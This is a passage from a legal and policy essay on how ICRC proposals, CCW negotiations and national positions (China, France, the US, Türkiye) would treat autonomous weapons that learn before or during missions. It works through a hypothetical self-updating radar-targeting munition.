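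The biggest difference is that patients don't try to mislead a scanner. The FDA does ask companies how they will prevent malicious additions to their data, but this is one question among dozens. It would be among the first for the munition, because the enemy controls many of the signals the munition learns from.

A protected set of test recordings gives some defence against corrupted training data. In their most extreme trial, Afdideh and colleagues fed their sepsis model 25,000 corrupted records. The system tests every version on a fixed set of patients that the corruption had not reached, and it rejected the retrained version, which detected only 42.8% of cases. A broader measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk had barely changed, so a check that used only that measure might have passed the update. A skilful enemy would try to change the munition's response only to signals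 that were not in the test recordings.

The enemy can also push the error rate above the 3% limit without corrupting any training data. The limit is reliable only if signals arrive in the same proportions as in the test. If the enemy discovers one signal that the updated classifier gets wrong, it can transmit that signal repeatedly, and the classifier will then be wrong far more than 3% of the time. A frozen classifier has the same weakness, but before launch engineers can look for the signals it misclassifies and warn the crew about them. If a classifier updates itself in flight, the enemy might find its misclassified signals before the engineers do.

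## The ICRC's proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons

A change plan allows a weapon to learn but limits what the learning can do. The ICRC instead wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot foresee and restricts all others. Whether the bounded radar munition would be legal under such a treaty depends on the exact wording, and the ICRC's wording has varied.

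### The wording from 2021 to 2026

The ICRC had been urging states since 2015 to agree on limits, but for years it left open whether these should be binding. In a position dated 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" because of their design or how people use them. A separate prohibition would cover weapons that target people, so a munition that attacked only radars could still be illegal if it was too unpredictable.

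In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, went further. Their *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* gave autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning as its example of what to prohibit, and described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description fits the munition that learns in flight but not a frozen classifier, though the call makes no exception for frozen models.

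Other ICRC statements are narrower. In a 2024 speech, the ICRC's president objected to "opaque" machine-learning algorithms controlling the use of force. An ICRC interviewee in Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’* gave the example of machines that "learn" on their own. These examples cover different weapons, since a weapon can be opaque without learning in use, and vice versa.

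The ICRC set out its proposal most fully in a position paper of October 2025, which it reissued that December with an executive summary. In the reissued version, the ICRC proposes prohibiting weapons that do not allow a user to "understand, predict and explain the system's functioning and effects". The 2021 test mentioned only effects.

In June 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* said that "non-deterministic AI" in particular makes weapons less predictable. Non-determinism is a poor description of the problem with learning. Software is non-deterministic if it can produce different results from the same inputs and starting point. The radar munition could be deterministic, so that engineers who replayed the same signals in the same order would always get the same parameters. Its user still couldn't predict what it would attack,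 because nobody knows at launch which signals it will receive.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call in August 2026, but they focused on machines that target people and did not mention machine learning or unpredictability. In November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

### The legal argument

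The ICRC does not present the prohibition as a wholly new idea. It derives it from a rule that already binds every state. Part V of the position paper contains most of the argument, and some of it goes back to 2021:

1. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires. In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use.
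2. People must direct the weapon and limit its effects. If it is autonomous, they must do so before they activate it.
3. They can do this only if they can reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike.
4. If the weapon functions in an opaque way, the lawyers who review it, the people who use it, or both may be unable to anticipate this. Using the weapon is then "tantamount to blind firing".
5. Machine learning heightens the concern when it allows the weapon's functioning to change after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee.
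6. Such a weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature, and existing law already prohibits it.
7. States disagree about what existing law requires, so a treaty should prohibit such weapons expressly.

The ICRC states this conclusion with varying confidence. In the executive summary, it writes that a lack of control over a weapon's effects "potentially" makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. In Part V, it writes that opacity can leave the user without control over a weapon's effects, "making it indiscriminate by nature", and then that weapons based on machine learning "would likely be" so. The original version of October 2025 has the same Part V but no executive summary, so the ICRC added "potentially" in the reissue. The change may reflect a reconsidered view or only the caution usual in summaries.

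The treaty's legal effect would depend on whether these weapons are indiscriminate by nature or only potentially so. If they are indiscriminate by nature, the treaty would restate a prohibition that applies even to states that refuse to join. If they are only potentially indiscriminate, each weapon needs a separate assessment, and a treaty prohibiting all of them would create new law that binds only the states that join.

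The range of weapons covered also varies. Part V and the executive summary single out weapons whose functioning changes after activation. In its final recommendations, the ICRC lists weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely to have unpredictable effects, whether or not they keep learning. Yet in 2019 it noted that developers usually freeze a model before deploying it.

### When a forecast is only a probability

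Part V also discusses swarms, whose members can interact in ways that nobody planned. The ICRC argues that a swarm's performance "cannot be absolutely known" and that people would have to forecast it from probability distributions. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects.

As it stands, this argument would also count against ordinary artillery, because gunners rely on probability distributions too. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction, the share that lands more than *k* times that distance away is 2 to the power −*k*². About one shell in 16 lands more than 100 metres away, and one in 512 lands more than 150 metres away. The gunner doesn't know where the next shell will fall, but can use these figures to keep the aiming point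 well away from a school.

The important difference is how far the distribution of errors can be trusted. The gun's pattern depends on its barrel, its ammunition and the weather, and will be much the same tomorrow. The learning munition's errors depend on which signals it receives and in what order, both of which the enemy can influence, so a commander's estimate of their distribution might be wrong. This is a good argument against some learning weapons, but it is narrower than the argument in Part V. It also fits better with the final recommendation, in which the ICRC asks only that users can predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty".

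### A frozen model that nobody can explain

Whether the ICRC's proposal would prohibit the frozen radar munition depends on the treaty's wording. Engineers can measure how often the munition's neural network misclassifies signals, but can hardly explain any single classification. The munition would therefore be illegal under a treaty requiring that users can understand, predict and explain a weapon. It would be legal if the treaty prohibited only weapons that nobody can understand, predict or explain, because engineers can predict its error rate.

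The ICRC uses "and" in its 2021 position and in the final recommendations of the later paper, but "or" in that paper's executive summary. It probably means the same thing by both, but negotiators would have to choose one.

One objection is that the legal test concerns what a weapon does, not how it works inside. The customary rule requires that a weapon can be directed and its effects limited, but not that its software can be explained. Anti-personnel mines are easy to explain, and states prohibited them anyway. Conversely, a munition that nobody could explain might attack only military radars for its whole service life. On this view, an unexplainable weapon can be discriminating, and testing should determine whether it is.

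In reply, the ICRC's 2021 background paper argues that machine learning makes the process hard to understand and "therefore" hard to predict. This doesn't necessarily follow for a frozen model, because engineers can measure its error rate without understanding it. But the inference is much stronger when conditions change. Engineers who know that a classifier relies on pulse length can work out that it will have trouble on a coast full of short-pulsed harbour radars. If they don't know what it relies on, they have to test it on that coast or avoid using it there.

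Users also need to understand less about the weapon than the proposal first suggests. The ICRC compares an autonomous weapon with a precision-guided bomb. The crew must know whether the bomb steers by satellite navigation or by laser, because the enemy can fake satellite signals and block a laser with smoke, but they aren't expected to read the guidance code. By that standard, the user of the frozen munition needs to know what its seeker detects, how often it is wrong, and how it responds to rain and decoys, all of which engineers can find out by testing.

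The ICRC also wants users to understand how the weapon defines its target profile, and the frozen network does worse on this requirement. Its profile is whatever scores 0.95 or more, and nobody can write down where that boundary lies. A strict reviewer might reject the munition for this reason, while a more lenient one might accept a large set of test results instead of a definition, provided that the armed force used the munition only in the conditions tested. The lenient reading seems better, since the rule is meant to let people limit a weapon's effects.

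Explanation has a second purpose, on which the ICRC relied in 2021: helping to establish who is responsible after an unlawful strike. The later paper treats accountability as beyond its scope and refers only briefly to what the law requires after an attack, but it keeps the word "explain". If the model was frozen, investigators who had a recording of the signal could run it through an identical copy of the classifier, confirm the score, and vary the pulses to see what had raised it. They could not do the same for the munition that learned in flight unless it had transmitted its updates, because the explosion would have destroyed the only copy of its final parameters.

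### Updates before and after activation

If the munition learned only between missions, and engineers tested and froze each new version before launch, the warning in Part V would not apply. The munition would not change after activation, which the ICRC considers the start of an attack. It would be subject to the restrictions on permitted weapons, and to a new legal review after any update that affected how it selects or engages targets. But the 2023 call's condemnation of weapons whose software writes itself would still apply.

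The ICRC's general test, whether the user can predict a weapon's effects, handles some cases better than its example of weapons whose functioning changes after activation. A munition could retrain itself overnight and take off at dawn without anybody testing the result. Its functioning would not change after activation, but its user would know no more about it than if it had changed in flight. The general test covers this munition because it applies regardless of when the weapon was last updated.

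A ship's air-defence system raises the reverse problem. If it stays activated for thirty days, every nightly update comes after activation, even if engineers have tested the new version just as thoroughly. The crew could solve this by switching to a mode in which a person must approve each shot, installing the tested update, and then reactivating the system. This gives someone an occasion to decide whether the new version is fit to use.

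It is less clear whether one legal review could approve a whole range of future versions, as the FDA does for medical devices. The ICRC wants a new review when a weapon's functioning changes, to ensure that it remains lawful. A state could argue that its reviewers had already considered every version the plan allowed. But if the plan were as loose as the one that permits disagreement on 2% of signals, their review would have covered little, because that limit restricts how many answers can change but does little to restrict which ones.

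### The bounded munition

The munition with all five limits learns only on the ground, so it is in much the same position as any other munition that engineers test between missions. Versions that learn in flight would have more difficulty meeting the requirements of the proposed treaty.

If the 2% limit is a munition's only safeguard, its user knows roughly how many classifications may have changed but not which ones. The ICRC regards activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it as an indiscriminate attack, so activating this munition anywhere near civilian radars would probably count as one, even with the limit.

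The case is different for a munition that also carries a frozen copy of its original classifier, which can block attacks on any new target. This munition's targeting parameters change, and in 2021 the ICRC gave changes to "targeting parameters over time" as an example of the kind of functioning it objected to. But the munition's user knows everything that the frozen munition's user knows about what could trigger an attack. The only new uncertainty is which military radars it will fail to attack.

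If the treaty's test covers only effects, this munition should pass whenever its frozen original does. If the test also covers functioning, the munition could fail, because nobody can predict how its learning part will develop. The treaty would then prohibit a weapon that was no more dangerous to civilians than a legal one. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring users to understand the weapon's functioning only as far as needed to predict and limit its effects.

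Finally, an armed force might let a munition learn freely but use it only in a closed area of sea. Its effects on civilians would be limited because none would be present. It could still fail the other half of the customary rule, which requires that people can direct it at a specific military objective. If learning had changed its target profile enough, the munition might attack a weather buoy, and the user would have had no reason to expect it to attack a warship instead.

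The ICRC also wants to confine the permitted autonomous weapons to places without civilians. If states accepted and obeyed that restriction, the prohibition on unpredictable weapons would add fairly little protection for civilians. The prohibition would matter mainly if civilians entered the area unexpectedly or if states rejected the restriction, and either is quite possible.

### How certain is "sufficiently"?

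The ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so which ones the treaty would prohibit depends on what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. The ICRC does not set a numerical threshold, and UNIDIR has doubted whether anyone yet knows how to measure one.

The amount of testing needed depends on what probability counts as "reasonably certain". Suppose the munition will pass 200 civilian transmitters on a flight, and a commander wants a 95% chance that it attacks none of them. If its errors are independent, the chance of attacking any one transmitter can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about one in 3,900. To be 95% confident that the munition meets this limit, engineers would need to test it on about 11,700 civilian signals without a single failure. If the commander wants a 99% chance, the limit falls to about one in 19,900, and engineers would need to test nearly 60,000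 signals without a failure. A commander could reasonably claim to be "reasonably certain" under either standard, but the stricter one requires about five times as much evidence.

The bounded munition's 2% limit on changed answers is almost eighty times the error rate that the less demanding commander could accept. The munition would need a separate and far stricter limit for civilian signals, including kinds that nobody had recorded, and it is hard to see how engineers could check that it met this limit.

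Weapons treaties sometimes use exact criteria. For example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, which an inspector can count. Each submunition must detect and engage a single target and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. But none of the weapons treaties the ICRC cites as models prohibits a weapon because its users do not understand it well enough.

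IHL also contains many inexact words, such as "excessive" in the rule on proportionality and "feasible" in the rule on precautions. Armed forces work with these words, but commanders apply them to a particular attack, when they know something about the place and the target, whereas engineers have to apply a prohibition on a type of weapon years earlier. A commander, or a reviewer with test results, can therefore use "sufficiently" as a standard, but the word gives designers little guidance unless states add something more specific, such as a list of the conditions in which the weapon must be tested.

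### Existing law, or grades of risk

The ICRC writes that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes and stop the development of unacceptable weapons. It still sees a need for a treaty because states draw different conclusions from the same rules, and because existing law does not settle every humanitarian and ethical question. A common text would also make clear to developers what they may build.

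That answer is persuasive for a munition that learns in flight. The manufacturer's government could decide in good faith that a reasonable error rate on the test range was enough, while another government could decide that only the version in use at the moment of the strike counted. Neither would be obviously wrong, because the customary rule contains nothing about software that changes. But a treaty would help only if it settled that disagreement, and a requirement of sufficient predictability alone would let both governments keep their views.

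Another objection is that a learning weapon might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. In 2021, the ICRC rejected comparisons between machines and people. It wanted to compare people using weapons against targets they choose with people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, who necessarily know less about what they will hit. This is a reasonable argument about autonomy in general, but it does not help an armed force that already has a frozen radar munition choose between that and a learning version, because the user does not choose the specific target in either case.

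In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Alexander Blanchard, Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues propose replacing the line between prohibited and permitted weapons with several grades of risk. They adapt a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, and place a weapon in a risk matrix according to the likelihood and severity of harm. States and other interested parties would deliberate to set the thresholds for tolerable risk.

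Such a scheme would suit the radar munition in some ways. The same learning software might pose a low risk in a closed area of sea, a moderate risk over a desert and an intolerable risk along an inhabited coast. Designers would have a reason to add a frozen copy or a shorter time limit, because either change would put the weapon in a lower risk grade. Under an outright prohibition, the weapon might still be banned after a partial improvement.

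Somebody has to estimate the likelihood of harm, but learning after activation makes that estimate unreliable. A regulator could assume the worst wherever it had no good estimate. For a weapon that learned freely among civilians, this would have much the same effect as the ICRC's prohibition.

The ICRC can also point to the history of landmines. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could remain active. A year later, most of them decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and prohibited them. The ICRC adds that prohibitions have worked best when states adopted them before anyone had fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. No one has confirmed the use of a weapon that learns after activation, so states may still be able to prohibit such weapons before anyone fields them.

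The landmine precedent supports the ICRC's proposed prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people better than its proposed prohibition on unpredictable ones. States prohibited mines that a person sets off but only restricted anti-vehicle mines. They based this distinction on what triggers the mine, which anybody can check, rather than on how well its user could predict the result.

### What the ICRC accepted in August 2026

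The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls a draft text from the CCW talks a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. One paragraph of the draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". Another requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC considers that together these paragraphs put into practice the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

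The ICRC proposed two additions, a prohibition on weapons that people trigger and a restriction to targets that are military by nature. Neither concerns unpredictability or learning. The ICRC has not withdrawn its own wording, and it still refers states to its position paper for what a final treaty should contain. But the draft prohibition it endorsed covers only the use of a weapon, not its development, and considers only the weapon's effects. Under that draft, the munition with the frozen copy would be treated the same way as its frozen original. The munition that came to score a harbour radar at 0.96 would be illegal to use along that coast, but a state could still build it.

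## What states have proposed for weapons that learn

The draft that the ICRC endorsed in August 2026 came out of talks under the CCW. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a rule on weapons that learn, and they don't all want to prevent the same thing. A state may fear that a weapon will stop performing as it did in tests (technical predictability), that commanders will be unable to anticipate its actions (operational predictability), or that operators will no longer understand it.

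### China: a ban with five conditions

In April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva called for a new protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), campaigners at the talks reported that China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the delegation's call.

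China's position paper that year, which Lawfare quotes, listed five characteristics of such weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them almost word for word as the characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon. The weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, and it kills regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth characteristic is "evolution", meaning the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

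China suggested prohibiting only weapons that have all five characteristics, so the evolution condition narrows the ban. A weapon that killed everyone it encountered and that nobody could switch off would fall outside the ban if its software were frozen, although existing law would still forbid its use. The radar munition that learns in flight would also fall outside it, because it attacks only what it classifies as air-defence radars. Even if the munition were less selective, an abort button would exempt it. Lawfare warned in 2018 that such a narrow ban could be merely symbolic while implicitly legitimising the development of other autonomous weapons.

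The idea of evolution beyond expectations could still be useful on its own. It concerns what a weapon becomes able to do, regardless of whether the weapon learns overnight or in flight, and it implies that learning within expectations is acceptable. A plan that fixed in advance what a munition may learn would put those expectations in writing. China offered no way to measure them, but it encouraged more specific criteria for "evolution".

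### France: weapons that change their own rules

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, made a different proposal in April 2021. It defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for its use, and can decide to act without any human commander assessing the situation. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons but accepted weapons to which commanders delegate tasks within set limits.

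This comes closer than China's definition to what goes wrong with the radar munition, which changes its rule for engaging targets. Whether the munition goes beyond its framework depends on what the framework contains. Suppose the order at noon was to attack air-defence radars inside a box until nine o'clock. When the munition dives on the harbour radar, it is inside the box, on time, and attacking what its software counts as an air-defence radar. A framework that also limited changes to the classifier would catch the problem. The bounded munition has such a framework, since it retrains itself only on the ground and within five limits fixed in advance, so it would be acceptable.

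In Geneva, France has also used a narrow definition of autonomy. In 2017 it described lethal autonomous weapons as those with no human supervision once activated, according to *CCW Report*, an account of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. That definition would exclude any munition whose operator could watch it and call off an attack, however much the munition learned. France has since supported work on a common text. It was one of the 42 High Contracting Parties (2025) that submitted a joint paper on the draft, and it accepted the chair's revised version in September 2026. At the time, it reminded other delegations that the text was not a treaty, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

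### The United States: test the weapon again

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for approving autonomous weapons but does not ban any type. The radar munition would need the agreement of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A ship's air-defence system would usually be exempt if operators supervised it and it defended the ship against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers the kind of weapon that might stay switched on longest and so learn the most.

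After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested appropriately to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers look for new "operating states" and, if the Pentagon's director of operational testing orders it, test the weapon's behaviour in each new or revised state.

This rule does not mention machine learning, so its effect on the munition depends on what an operating state is. The directive defines it as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A classifier's parameters form a vector, so on a literal reading every update creates a revised operating state. If the director ordered tests of every such state, a munition that updated itself in flight could not comply, because it would be using each new version before anyone had tested it. On a narrower reading, operating states are modes such as searching, diving and self-destructing,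 and learning would not change them. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the directive does not explain how to apply it to changes a weapon makes by itself during a mission.

The directive otherwise encourages frequent updates. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, partly to correct unintended behaviour. This suits retraining between missions. But a testing guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) lists the fast pace of configuration changes among the reasons evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests.

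Under the directive, a modified weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Officials could presumably define that scope to include future updates, much as the FDA does when it approves changes to medical software in advance. The bounded munition could then be updated every night without new approval, though somebody would still have to test it. The directive also protects operators' understanding to some extent by requiring clear displays and a periodic review of their training, but it does not require anyone to brief a crew after each update.

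These rules may be changing. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. CSIS wants the new version to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Retraining the classifier would then mean modifying a weapon, not just one of its parts. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

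### Türkiye: limits on the mission, but no treaty

Türkiye accepts some limits on autonomous weapons but opposes a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the other delegations on 4 September 2026 that it interpreted the draft's paragraph on changes to a weapon's mission as letting weapons act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect themselves, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Türkiye also rejected any suggestion that people must have constant, direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

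Türkiye's position was about autonomy in general and did not mention learning. Applied to the munition, it would seem to allow learning at any time, even in flight, as long as the mission remained the one a person had authorised. It would certainly allow the bounded munition. Türkiye added that the text must not require states to share source code or training data, without which other governments would find it hard to check that a learning weapon had stayed within its limits.

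| State | Property it mainly protects | Does its rule cover learning between missions? | Does its rule cover learning after activation? | The bounded munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Operational predictability | Only if the weapon has the other four marks | Only if the weapon has the other four marks | Acceptable |
| France | Operational predictability | Yes, if the weapon exceeds its framework and acts without human assessment | Yes, on the same conditions | Acceptable |
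| United States | Technical predictability, and to some extent understanding | Yes, through new tests | In principle, but nobody could do the tests in time | Allowed after senior approval |
| Türkiye | Operational predictability | Only through limits on the mission | Only through limits on the mission | Allowed |

The four positions differ more about the munition that learns freely in flight than about the bounded munition. Yet only the American retesting rule, read literally, would clearly block the freely learning munition. China and France each object to weapons that meet all of several conditions, and this munition can avoid meeting at least one condition on each country's list.

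### When does a changed weapon need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. China has joined the protocol, as the ICRC's law and policy blog notes. The United States and Türkiye have not, but US Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews, including reviews of intended modifications.

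It is hard to decide when a weapon that changes itself has become "new". Suppose the radar munition retrains itself on three nights:

- On Monday, the scores of all signals shift slightly, but none crosses the attack threshold.
- On Tuesday, the munition learns to recognise a new air-defence radar, which produces 10% of the signals along the coast.
- On Wednesday, it starts to classify a harbour radar as a target. Harbour radars produce 0.2% of the signals.

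If every software change required a new review, lawyers would have to review Tuesday's update even though it did not change what the munition would attack. Reviews could be limited to "significant" changes, but the number of signals affected is a poor measure of significance. Although Tuesday's update affected fifty times as many signals as Wednesday's, Wednesday's matters far more in law because it adds a civilian object to the target profile.

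A better trigger for review would be an update that lets the weapon attack a kind of object the last review did not consider. Monday's update would need no review, Tuesday's would need a short one, and Wednesday's should fail. However, this legal safeguard depends on earlier technical testing, because the lawyers would hear about the harbour radar only if the engineers had a recording of one and had tested the new version on it.

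When a munition learns in flight, lawyers have no time to review each version. A government could argue that no new review is necessary, because the weapon it approved included the learning program, and that program has not changed. This argument is partly reasonable. A mine with a timer that disarms it after thirty days doesn't need a second review once it is disarmed, because lawyers know in advance everything the timer can do. But they can't foresee everything the learning program will do, because its results depend on signals that the enemy partly controls.

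The reviewers would need something that limits those results, such as the frozen copy of the classifier that can veto any new target. Article 36 lets them find a weapon lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, so without such a limit they could still approve the munition for a closed area of sea, but probably not for a coast with working harbours. Governments that take their existing duty to review weapons seriously therefore have a reason to insist on bounded learning.

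### The Geneva draft

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent thirty days in formal meetings from 2024 to 2026. It worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, recommends that states prevent a weapon from "significantly" changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning".

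Whether the radar munition violates this clause depends mainly on what "mission parameters" means. If the term means the limits that the draft mentions just before the clause, such as the types of targets, the duration and the area, the munition changes none of them. Its orders are still to attack air-defence radars, even after its software has begun to count a harbour radar as one. If the term includes the target profile, the munition violates the clause. A government could argue that mission parameters are something else, because the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon refers separately to "the parameters of the target(s)".

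"Real-time" learning clearly includes learning in flight. Overnight retraining is probably not real-time, but the clause would still apply to it if the munition changed its mission parameters and took off without anyone approving the new version. The bounded munition probably complies, because people set its limits in advance and its software cannot change its purpose, area or time limit.

Some participants worried about the word "significantly", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A few also pointed out that AI systems change continuously, and wanted modifications to lead to new training and technical support, which would help crews understand the version they are using.

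Other paragraphs of the December draft recommend that states test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators to understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and provide understandable displays. They also recommend that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligatory rather than recommended.

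The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists four later versions: a rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the delegations that for the September revision he had removed a paragraph that, as Austria noted, dealt with manufacturing. In the December draft, the corresponding paragraph told states not to make, acquire or stockpile autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for training and countermeasures. Some governments would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties, so he left the matter for future negotiations.

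He had also replaced "substantially" with "material", apparently in the clause on mission parameters, to make it less ambiguous. This may not help, because deciding whether adding one harbour radar to the target profile is a material change is no easier than deciding whether it is a significant one.

Another small amendment may matter more. The text now asked states to ensure that a weapon *can* be understood, because In den Bosch thought it was difficult to ensure that people do understand it. With a week of study, an engineer might be able to understand an updated classifier that the lieutenant supervising the munition does not. The engineer's understanding would satisfy the new wording, even though the lieutenant has to decide whether to call off the munition's dive.

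Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep the requirement that only a human can change a weapon's "target and mission parameters". That phrase would cover the harbour radar much more clearly than "mission parameters" alone. The text still had a paragraph on mission parameters (36D) when Türkiye made its statement on the last day, hours before the group adopted its report. The chair also put on record that a weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses its own targets from a category, so the text covers a munition set to hunt a type of radar.

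The group adopted the report by consensus that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's insistence on human control and judgment but blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

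### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, to endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Governments had already stated their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. A transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Austria arguing that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and calling for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate with broad support, and China wanted one that everyone could accept. The ICRC (2026)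 had urged states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027.

Support for negotiations was growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members in favour in August, and by early September Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128, a majority. By the conference, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But the CCW's rules require more than a majority, and the United States was among the countries that opposed a negotiating mandate.

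After negotiating into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose statement Ziegler reproduces, described it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and called it a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots and other campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. It did not include a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had wanted.

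For weapons that learn, the wording of a text matters more at first than whether it is legally binding. A binding treaty that protected only "mission parameters" might still allow a munition that attacks radars to change its own target profile. If a nonbinding text covered target profiles, engineers would at least know which changes need a person's approval. The drafters could agree on this wording without deciding whether to ban anything. They would still need consensus, and a government that wants its weapons to adapt to new enemy radars during a mission has a reason to keep the wording vague.
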